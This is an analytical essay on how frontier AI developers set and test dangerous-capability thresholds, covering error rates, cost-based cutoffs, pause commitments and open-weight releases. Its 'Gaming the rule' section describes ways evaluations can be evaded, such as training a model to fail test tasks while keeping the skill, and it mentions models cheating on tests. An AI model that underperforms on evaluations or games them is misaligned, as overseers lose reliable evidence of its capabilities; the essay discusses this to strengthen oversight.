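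| Google | An alert threshold, meant to go off before the critical level | No test cutoff or error rate | Google's governance bodies | Closer assessment, then mitigations |
| Amazon's trial | Positive evidence of a significant and large improvement | 5% level after correction; 10% of the metric's range | Amazon | More mitigation and a retest |
| EU code | Failure to show that the risk is acceptable | None; the developer defines risk tiers and a safety margin | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | No release or further development until the risk is acceptable |
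| SB 53 | Whatever the developer's published framework specifies | None | The developer; the state attorney general enforces | The developer must follow its framework |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | None | The developer, with a state oversight office | Much the same as SB 53 |

The EU code is the closest to a clearance test. A company that signs it may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and must leave a margin for problems such as weak elicitation. In the running example, lowering the clearance score from 13 to 8 created such a margin. However, each company chooses how large a margin to leave.

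SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and then do what they published. A developer that publishes a vague threshold therefore has little to violate. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.1% of the value of a $1 billion release.

The documents that developers write to comply with these laws can also be narrower than their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go further. Anthropic divides its documents similarly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and doesn't bind the company at all on internal use of its models. A developer may therefore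 be able to violate its better-known policy without breaking the law.

### Acting when danger can't be ruled out

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied its safeguards for High biological capability as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under an alarm test, OpenAI would have had no reason to act. In effect, it ran a clearance test that the model failed.

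The presumption would matter just as much for Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which ran the same summer. Its result gave no cause for alarm but didn't rule out a doubling of novices' success rate, so a regulator worried about a doubling couldn't have cleared the models either.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but that its April 2025 framework revision allowed it to release high-risk models with appropriate safeguards. A precautionary High rating could have blocked ChatGPT agent under the old rule, whereas the new one let OpenAI apply the rating and still launch. Developers will probably give cautious ratings more readily when those ratings restrict them less, which is one advantage of a mild response.

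In the Astra case, OpenAI moved from one presumption to the other. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before from internal evaluations and expert assessments. By August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met it.

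OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model, and its last announcement reported positive evidence of it. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, it would have started treating the model as a possible Critical case 25 days later. Acting 25 days earlier is a substantial gain because the Critical threshold calls for safeguards during development as well as before release.

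One correct early warning is poor evidence of how often such warnings are wrong. A clearance test can hold back most acceptable models, as it did in the running example when danger started at a 15% success rate. If OpenAI's tests are similar, OpenAI will often be unable to rule out danger in harmless models. It hasn't published the error rates needed to check this.

Once a developer has acted, it also has to decide how much assurance it needs that its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, approves of the direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The capability test's error rates don't help with this decision, because a developer can correctly identify a dangerous model and then release it with safeguards that don't work.

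### An estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to a numerical rule among the developers' general policies. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

Acceleration counts as dramatic if all of the following are true:

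- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would otherwise expect.
- The rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate even further if the trend continues.

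Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If baseline progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, the doubled rate multiplies it by 81. Doubling the rate is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. In its review of the report's section on automated R&D, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 15 models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

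A factor of 1.97 is below 2, but no realistic test could separate the two. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, then at a 5% error rate Anthropic could rule out a doubling only if the estimate were below 1.67, and could establish one only if it were above 2.33. Ruling out a doubling with an estimate of 1.97 would require a standard error of less than 0.02. The estimate is strong evidence that progress had accelerated, but almost no evidence about whether its pace had doubled. The policy doesn't specify what happens when a doubling can be neither established nor ruled out, so someone has to decide.

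Experts outside that review reached different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, so she and her colleagues differed in the evidence they had as well as in how they judged it.

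Anthropic has changed the definition itself. In April, it clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it decided that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. The distinction is sensible, but it took effect on July 8, one week before the date METR's review covers. As with scoring rules, a developer should settle the definition well before it looks at the data.

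### Why Anthropic acts on expectations

On November 10, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covers only that model, while the statement to regulators is about the direction of the company's research.

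A developer that waits for observed results to show faster progress will respond late. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 15 points a year, and the rate doubles to 30. The developer finishes a model every two months, and each model's score varies by about 3 points around the trend. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the doubling 59% of the time after six months and 84% after eight. In those eight months, the developer would have made 16 months of progress at the normal rate.

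Anthropic's first filing, in October, warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later, Anthropic added that this delay had already occurred. It thus admitted a missed detection but gave no rate for such misses.

Acting on a forecast reduces the delay but makes the decision harder to check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern when the threshold is for dangerous acceleration. Anthropic could still publish the accuracy of its earlier forecasts without revealing the current ones.

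### Reaching one biological threshold but not the next

In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the second. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

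CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches this threshold if a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise is otherwise the main barrier. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a new model can't be judged below the threshold merely because last year's model was nearly as helpful.

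The verdict "not CB-2" can mean either that Anthropic ruled the capability out or that it found too little evidence to confirm it. A clearance test would support the first reading by putting an upper bound on the model's ability. Without such a bound, the verdict could also come from a weak test that found too little evidence in a dangerous model.

It is hard to imagine a trial that could settle whether the model helps a team as much as a specialist would. A trial with 50 teams per arm would need 50 of the few hundred specialists. With five teams per arm, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. If such a small study found no difference, the model might match a specialist, which would be the sign of danger, or the study might have missed a real gap. Evaluators therefore have to rely on smaller tests, and experts have to judge what the results imply about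 the whole task.

The verdict affects Anthropic's own safeguards less than the definitions suggest. At CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers that block dangerous requests, control access, search for ways around its safeguards, and maintain security measures. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and share with policymakers the most worrying routes to a weapon. At that level, it also recommends that developers protect their models from much better-equipped thieves, but it does not promise to do so alone.

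The policy's standard of evidence also differs between dangers. For CB-1, the model must have the ability to help, while for sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive work, it's enough that the system could plausibly carry it out. In the running example, a score of 14 out of 100 leaves a 20% success rate plausible, but the alarm requires 16. This difference in wording can move a cutoff as much as a change in the false-alarm rate can, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

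### The pledge to pause

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic also presumed danger when deciding whether a model was near that level. A later version, in force in 2025, allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were ready.

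Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic adds in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. The old pledge was less binding than many readers thought, but they could learn from it what the company would do if its safeguards weren't ready.

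Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have.

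Under these conditions, even if Anthropic were certain that its model was dangerous, it would have no commitment to delay without strong evidence about other companies' secret work. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. An outsider who knew the exact error rates of every capability test still couldn't predict whether Anthropic would pause.

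According to Fortune, the 2025 revision of OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to consider releasing a model with a critical risk if another laboratory has already released a similar one.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, and it soon chose to delay. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had raised its safety and security standards and postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The reporters disagreed about which activity had stopped. This disagreement would be less likely if a published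 rule had named the action in advance.

Anthropic is considering another update to the policy, this one intended to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

### The case for expert judgement

Anthropic's first policy was closer to a fixed rule. It specified tests in advance, set a minimum effort for elicitation, and required a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a reasoned case that a model is far enough from each threshold. It argued that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It also thought the science of evaluations was too immature for anyone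 to know how large the buffer should be.

The first year under the old rule supports some of this. Anthropic admitted that one round of evaluations was three days late because staff wanted to improve the elicitation. Counting the delay as a breach while ignoring the better elicitation gets the priorities wrong. But some evaluations also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This supports a stricter rule, because the staff could choose the methods and chose weak ones.

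Experts can also use evidence that doesn't fit into a score, such as signs that a model cheated, that a router was misconfigured, or that a hidden token limit lowered the model's performance. No single test measures the capabilities described in the two biological thresholds, so a developer who reduced them to one number would be measuring something else, however precisely.

### The case for stating error rates anyway

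Judgement also has a false-alarm rate and a detection power. A committee that reviews many models will stop some acceptable ones and pass some dangerous ones. Unless someone measures how often each error happens, the committee can't know whether it is too cautious or not cautious enough.

Experts have made large errors about uplift. The superforecasters and experts surveyed about the laboratory trial expected about five times as many novices to succeed with models as did. These forecasts erred on the side of caution, but Anthropic erred in the other direction when it was late to recognize its own acceleration.

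Experts can also reach a correct conclusion without adequately justifying it. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report and concluded that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had warned the same month that ruling out its research threshold was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This replaces a hard judgement with an easier one, but means writing some unnecessary reports.

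Readers can interpret experts' descriptions of risk differently. The main claims about misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* include statements that one kind of misalignment is "very unlikely" and that certain harms are "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Two readers could accept both claims and still disagree by a factor of ten about the remaining risk. A probability range beside each phrase would make that disagreement visible.

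Adding more experts may not help much if they all rely on the same evidence. If five people each recognise a dangerous model 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of them will recognise it 84% of the time. If they all read the same misleading test results, the figure stays at 70%. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one officer make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for proceeding depends heavily on comparison with competitors. An outside reviewer adds most when it brings its own evidence. Anthropic requires an outside review if a report on a highly capable model has redactions that would keep a reader from judging the risk.

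A developer could measure its experts' error rate much as it would a test's, by giving them anonymous files on earlier models and counting their mistakes. Some of these models would have been judged acceptable on other grounds, and others deliberately trained to have a dangerous capability. If the experts raised no alarm on 59 independent acceptable models, the developer could be 95% confident that their false-alarm rate was below 5%. If they raised an alarm on each of ten dangerous models, it could be 95% confident that their detection power was above 74%. These figures would probably overstate the experts' accuracy, because they might recognise some models from the details, and artificial dangerous models may be easier to spot than real ones.

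The developer could also combine a fixed cutoff with expert judgement, but which guarantee still holds depends on whether experts may cancel alarms or add them. If they may only cancel alarms, the false-alarm rate can't rise above the planned 4.0% in the running example, but detection power falls. Cancelling a quarter of the correct alarms would reduce it from 87% to 65%. If they may only add alarms, power can't fall, but the false-alarm rate may rise. Adding alarms for 10% of the acceptable models that the test had passed would raise it to about 14%. For a clearance test, a regulator can keep its limit on false clearance by allowing experts to withhold clearance but not to grant it against the score.

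## When should a result lead to a pause, stricter release rules or another test?

The share of alarms that are right depends on the false-alarm rate, the detection power and how likely danger was before the test. A false-alarm rate of 4% therefore doesn't mean that 96% of alarms are right.

Jenkins and Peacock (2011), in *The power of Bayesian evidence in astronomy*, give the formula. If θ is the prior odds of danger, the probability that an alarm is right is

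θ × power / (alpha + θ × power).

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous and succeeds on 20% of hacking attempts, and a 90% chance that it succeeds on only 10%. Reaching the cutoff of 16 successes in 100 attempts raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 71%, and falling short lowers it to 1.5%. If a dangerous model succeeds only 15% of the time, those probabilities become 55% and 6%.

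| Probability of danger before the test | After an alarm (danger means 20%) | After silence | After an alarm (danger means 15%) | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 71% | 1.5% | 55% | 6% |
| 50% | 96% | 12% | 92% | 37% |

The 71% is an average over all the scores that set off the alarm. A score of 16 raises the probability of danger only to 27%, while a score of 20 raises it to 90%. A score of 15 doesn't set off the alarm but still raises the probability to 14%. A developer that knows the score should therefore use it to estimate the probability of danger, even if the alarm depends only on whether the score reaches the cutoff.

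These figures also depend on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate them. If the tasks come in ten families with a correlation of 0.1, acceptable models set off the alarm more often, so an alarm raises the probability from 10% to only about 47%.

### A cutoff based on costs

A 14% chance of danger may be enough to justify action if the harm would be severe. Kaur derives a rule for this from the costs of the two errors. Let L be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a needless action, and O the prior odds of danger. Doing nothing has an expected cost of the probability of danger times the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of the probability that the model is acceptable times the cost of a needless action. Acting is cheaper when the odds of danger after the test exceed 1/L. Those odds are O times the likelihood ratio, so the developer should act when

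likelihood ratio > 1/(L × O).

This is still a likelihood-ratio test, so in the running example it is still a cutoff on the number of successes. Only the position of the cutoff changes:

| Cost of a miss relative to a needless action (L) | Cutoff if the prior is 10% | False-alarm rate | Power at a true rate of 20% | Cutoff if the prior is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1.0% | 73% | 21 |
| 10 | 15 | 7.3% | 92% | 18 |
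| 100 | 12 | 30% | 99% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 68% | 99.9% | 12 |

With a prior of 10%, the cutoff of 16 is best only if L, how bad a miss is relative to a needless pause, is between about 3 and 6. Few people who worry about catastrophic misuse would put it that low. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the cutoff should be 12, and the developer should accept false alarms on 30% of acceptable models.

Increasing the test to 200 attempts, with L still at 100, cuts the false-alarm rate from 30% to about 7% and raises the power above 99%. The best cutoff is then 27 successes. High stakes are therefore a reason to run more attempts as well as to lower the cutoff.

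The rule can also determine how many prompts a test needs. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is dangerous, has an L of 100 and wants to release the model after a test with no harmful responses. If a dangerous model responds harmfully 1% of the time and an acceptable one half as often, the test needs 915 prompts. If the dangerous model's rate is 0.01%, and the acceptable model's is still half that, the test needs about 92,000. With a 10% prior, the test in the first case would need about 480 prompts. The harm rate matters much more than the prior, because a rate a hundred times lower takes about a hundred times as many prompts, while the required number changes only with the logarithm of the prior odds.

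### The precedent in drug approval

Medical researchers have calculated how error rates would change if they depended on the stakes. Clinical trials conventionally limit the false-positive rate, the probability of approving a drug that doesn't work, to 2.5%. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the rate that would minimise expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer it was 23.9% to 27.8%, because patients with no other treatment lose a great deal if a regulator rejects a drug that works. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than the convention.

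An earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, shows how the method works:

1. It measures the severity of each disease on a scale from 0 to 1, using national data on deaths and years lived with disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
2. It measures the side effects of an ineffective drug on the same scale, at 0.07 for every disease.
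3. It gives the drug an even chance of working.
4. It adds the harm that the trial itself causes, because patients in it may take a bad drug and everyone else has to wait for a good one.
5. It then chooses the trial size and the cutoff together, to make the total expected harm as small as possible.

For pancreatic cancer, missing a good drug is about ten times as harmful per patient as approving a bad one (0.71/0.07). The working paper's best cutoff is the result where the likelihood ratio is about 0.1. This is Kaur's rule with an L of 10 and even prior odds.

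The calculation can also be run in reverse to find the assumptions that would justify a given threshold. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the conventional trial, with a 2.5% error rate and 90% power, would be the best choice for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. None of the 25 diseases they studied was that mild. A developer could do the same for its own alarm and publish the result, such as "our cutoff of 16 makes sense if the prior is 10% and a miss is three to six times as bad as a pause". Readers could then decide whether they agree with those assumptions.

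The precedent applies only partly to AI, because health agencies count deaths and disability every year but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI. The best error rate also depends heavily on the even prior. If the drug for pancreatic cancer had a 10% chance of working rather than 50%, and the trial stayed the same size, that rate would fall from 28% to about 8%.

Regulators haven't adopted the method as their standard either. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, conventional trials almost always keep to the 2.5% limit. But for Bayesian trials, the draft would also allow criteria that minimise expected loss, and these criteria could account for how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

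### Why fix the false-alarm rate anyway?

The cost-based rule depends on two disputed numbers, the prior and L, and small changes to them can cancel an alarm. Suppose a developer has a prior of 10% and an L of 5, so its cutoff is 16, and the model scores exactly 16. If someone at the company then successfully argues that the prior should have been 5%, the cutoff rises to 17 and the alarm is canceled, and no outsider can prove that 5% was wrong.

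The choice of L has a similar problem, because a developer that counts only its own losses will choose a lower L than a regulator would. The developer loses revenue and staff time during a pause, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous release. Current frameworks mostly do not address how to set L. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, where other industries would state the likelihood and severity of harm.

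Error rates are easier to check, because an auditor can rerun the test on reference models and count the alarms. Jenkins and Peacock make a related argument about astronomy, where a decision to build an expensive instrument is irrevocable. They consider it unrealistic for everyone to interpret the evidence in their own way, so a community needs to define a level of proof beforehand. They also warn that the odds suggested by a result have no obvious relationship to the error rates of a rule based on those odds. In the running example, a developer that waited for the conventional "decisive" odds of 148 to 1 would need 21 successes, and would miss a model with a 20% success rate 56% of the time.

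*considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, offers a reasonable defense of priors. It favors treating a prior as information from before the study rather than as a subjective belief, and notes that conventional trials already use such information to choose their sample size. The FDA draft asks companies to specify and justify their prior in the trial protocol, and suggests checking how the design performs under a range of plausible priors. An AI developer could do the same. Changing either the prior or L by a factor of ten moves the cutoff by only about three successes, so even people who disagree strongly can see how much their disagreement changes the cutoff.

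The advantage of error rates also depends on what developers publish. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly related the trials were. An auditor can't check a false-alarm rate without these figures.

A sensible compromise is to argue before the test about the priors and how bad each kind of error would be, use them to choose the false-alarm rate, and then keep to that rate. Kaur's proposed reporting template includes a line for the evidence threshold and the L and O used to set it. People will still disagree, but they will do so before anyone knows whose launch depends on the result.

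### A graded rule

A developer can respond to a result by delaying a release by two weeks, limiting who may use the model internally, or reading more of its logs. These responses are all far less burdensome than stopping development, so a single cutoff doesn't suit them all. Each response has its own L and its own cutoff.

Suppose a miss is five times as bad as a needless pause, and the prior is 10%. The cutoff for a pause is then 16. Suppose also that a package of cheap steps costs a twentieth as much as a pause and holds back the release until a second test is complete. If those steps prevent as much harm in the meantime, their L is 100 and their cutoff is 12. This gives a rule with three levels:

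| Successes in 100 attempts | Response | How often a 10% model scores this | 15% model | 20% model | Probability of danger (if danger means 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | Ordinary release rules, if the test was strong enough | 70% | 16% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 to 15 | Cheap, reversible steps and a larger test | 26% | 40% | 12% | 5% |
| 16 or more | Pause | 4% | 43% | 87% | 71% |

The undecided zone is wider here than in the earlier clearance test, which allowed scores up to 13, because the harm from missing a dangerous capability now determines the zone's lower edge.

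For the larger test, the developer could make 140 fresh attempts and pause if at least 21 succeed. The developer would then pause for an acceptable model 5.0% of the time over both stages, compared with 4.0% for the first test alone. The chance of detecting a 20% model would rise from 87% to 98%, and the chance of detecting a 15% model would rise from 43% to about 65%. Acceptable models would average about 136 attempts, since most never need the second test.

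With the costs assumed above, the second stage reduces the expected loss by about a third, even with the cost of the cheap steps included. The attempts themselves would cost about $60,000 at the median price that Help Net Security reported for GPT-6 Astra.

The right response to an early trigger depends on which models count as acceptable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that all developers add safeguards if a model completes the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack at least once within a budget of 100 million tokens. With ten attempts, a model that completes the attack 0.5% of the time would trigger this rule 4.9% of the time. If that model is acceptable, this false alarm rate might be low enough even for a pause. The rate rises to 65% for a model that completes the attack 10% of the time, so if that model is also acceptable, only a response that places little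 burden on the developer makes sense.

The same paper shows why the rule needs to include the response. OpenAI had a cybersecurity threshold and introduced safeguards for GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold, so Claude Mythos Preview triggered no protocol under it, even though the paper reports that this model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

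### Silence from a weak test

A developer should need more than the absence of an alarm to release a model under ordinary rules. Suppose it makes only ten attempts and sets the cutoff at 4. The false-alarm rate is 1.3%, but the power against a 20% model is only 12%. If there is no alarm, the probability of danger falls only from 10% to 9%. The developer has learned almost nothing, so it should release the model, if at all, under the rules it would use for an untested model.

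A simple way to account for uncertainty in a score is to base the release rules on its upper confidence bound. Scores of 1 in 10 and 10 in 100 are both 10%, but their 95% upper bounds are 39% and 16%. If danger starts at 20%, only the first model gets the stricter rules, but if it starts at 15%, both models do.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts ideas from bank regulation, proposes something similar. In its hypothetical example, a laboratory only partly discloses which tools its model can use, so the model's autonomy score is 0.70 with an interval from 0.55 to 0.85. The regulator bases the safety requirement on 0.85, the top of that interval. Too little testing also raises the requirement by itself, so a laboratory can't get easier treatment by testing less. This is the right incentive, because under a plain alarm test a developer gains from a weak study.

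Stricter release rules might limit access to identified users, require monitoring for dangerous requests, or make the developer wait before adding powerful tools. A promise from the developer to be careful isn't enough, because a weak test that found no dangerous capability would then again have no consequences.

### What ends each measure

When a developer sets the condition for starting a measure, it should also set the condition for ending it. Otherwise a pause may last until people lose patience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's framework as allowing a temporary shutdown until the company has developed "a more targeted response". This gives the shutdown an end condition, but doesn't specify how anyone would know that the response works.

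The conditions could be as follows:

- **Cheap steps** end when the larger test is complete. If the developer hasn't completed it by a stated date, the model moves to the stricter release rules.
- **A pause** ends when the model passes a clearance test, or when separate tests show that safeguards reduce the risk enough. If someone finds a fault in the original test, the developer repairs it and repeats the whole test.
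- **Stricter release rules** end after a clean result from a test with, say, 95% power against the smallest uplift of concern.

Ending a pause because a repeat of the same test raised no alarm would be a mistake. In the running example, the probability of danger after the first alarm is 71%. A second test with 15 or fewer successes, which raises no alarm, lowers it to about 25%, still two and a half times the probability before any testing. A score of 11 or less would lower it to about 4%. Ending the pause should therefore require a clearly lower score on the second test than would have avoided the alarm on the first.

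A clear end condition also makes it easier to start a pause, because a developer that fears being stuck in a long one will want very strong evidence before it begins. Suppose a miss is five times as bad as a three-month pause. A one-week pause is roughly a thirteenth as bad as a three-month one, so if the developer will extend it whenever a second test confirms the danger, the cutoff for starting it falls from 16 to 13.

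When a model is already in use, its developer needs time to respond to rising risk, so it may have to act on a forecast. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that keeps testing its safeguards after release. Experts try to get round them, and the developer converts the time they need into an estimate of risk. It must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before this estimate crosses the limit. The example allows one month for the response, as a stand-in for the developer's real response time, so the developer has to act on the risk it forecasts a month ahead. A developer that needs three months to respond would have to forecast three months ahead.

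### Alarm fatigue

Sensitive alarms only help if people keep taking them seriously. If a developer tests 20 acceptable models and versions a year, about six will score 12 or more, while on average fewer than one will score 16 or more. If only 1% of models are dangerous, about 3% of scores of 12 or more will come from dangerous models. Staff who have seen 30 such alarms turn out to be false will expect the next one to be false too.

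If staff dismiss some of the alarms from a lower cutoff, its benefit can disappear. A cutoff of 12 catches 99% of models with a 20% success rate, and a cutoff of 16 catches 87%. If staff always act on alarms at 16, the cutoff of 12 is better only if they act on at least 88% of its correct alarms. If they dismiss a third of those, they catch only 66% of the dangerous models.

The graded rule reduces this problem because staff don't have to believe that the model is dangerous to act on the frequent alarm. The alarm starts a second test and some extra monitoring, which can happen automatically. The developer should tell staff in advance that most scores between 12 and 15 will come from acceptable models, so that they don't take each one as evidence that the test is broken. It should also record what every alarm led to. If far more than 30% of acceptable models reach 12, the test is miscalibrated,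 and the developer should repair it before staff begin to ignore it.

### Gaming the rule

Publishing a cutoff lets outsiders check the decision, but it also gives the developer a score to stay under. The developer could train the model to fail the test's particular tasks without removing the underlying skill. An outside body can prevent this by keeping the tasks secret, and Kaur recommends that independent organisations hold test sets under controlled access. The public needs to know the cutoff and the number of attempts, but not the tasks. The developer could also run the test on a version that refuses to help with hacking, so the rule can require testing a version without refusal training.

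The undecided zone also gives a developer a chance to bias the result. A developer that gets a score of 14 may design the second test after seeing which tasks the model solved, and leave out tasks of that kind. Or it may repeat the second test until the model passes. A 20% model has about a 5% chance of passing a single test of 140 attempts, but about a 15% chance of passing at least one of three such tests. The developer should therefore describe the second test before running the first, and count only the first run of the second test.

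Developers will sometimes have good reasons to change a test, since the first version of any evaluation is likely to have faults. An outside reviewer could approve the change without seeing how it affects the score. If that isn't possible, the developer should report the results of both versions and act on the more worrying result.

None of this protects against weak elicitation. If the developer can't show with a positive control that its methods bring out the capability, it should treat a low score as inconclusive.

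### Releases that nobody can reverse

A developer can correct a mistaken release by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, but not when the weights are open, because anyone can download the model and run a copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that people have already modified thousands of open text models to remove them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this irreversibility makes every step before release more important.

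*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the triggers in pre-release evaluations must be more conservative for open models. It comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself, so it isn't simply an argument against releasing them.

The cost-based rule can suggest how much lower the cutoff should be for an open release. Suppose a dangerous model causes harm in proportion to the time it is available. Suppose also that a developer could withdraw a closed model after one month, while an open one would remain useful to attackers for two years. A miss would then cause 24 times as much harm with the open model. If L is 5 for the closed release, it is 120 for the open one, and the cutoff falls from 16 to 12.

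The lower cutoff also gives some protection against attackers who improve the model. If a model could succeed 20% of the time after fine-tuning but succeeds only 15% of the time in the test, a cutoff of 12 catches it 84% of the time, compared with 43% for a cutoff of 16.

The downside is that 30% of acceptable models would not get an immediate open release. Tse and colleagues list benefits that could be lost. Defenders use open models to find security flaws in their own systems, researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, and users of less common languages can adapt a model that its developer has neglected. Tse and colleagues also expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power.

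However, a needless delay postpones these benefits by months, while a mistaken open release can't be undone. This favours releasing in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. For a model that scores between 12 and 15, the developer could start with monitored access and publish the weights after the model passes a larger test.

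Developers can legitimately set a lower L if similar models are already public, since holding back one more model would prevent less harm. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about biological risk in tests before its release. But according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, other leading open models performed comparably.

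The argument becomes dangerous when every developer uses it in turn. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk can rise undetected if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose the best open model succeeds at 10% of hacking attempts, and experts say at the start that 20% would be worrying. If each new release adds two percentage points, each increase looks small, but the fifth release reaches 20%. To prevent this, a regulator can compare every release with the same fixed baseline and use the comparison with existing models only to estimate how much harm a delay would prevent.
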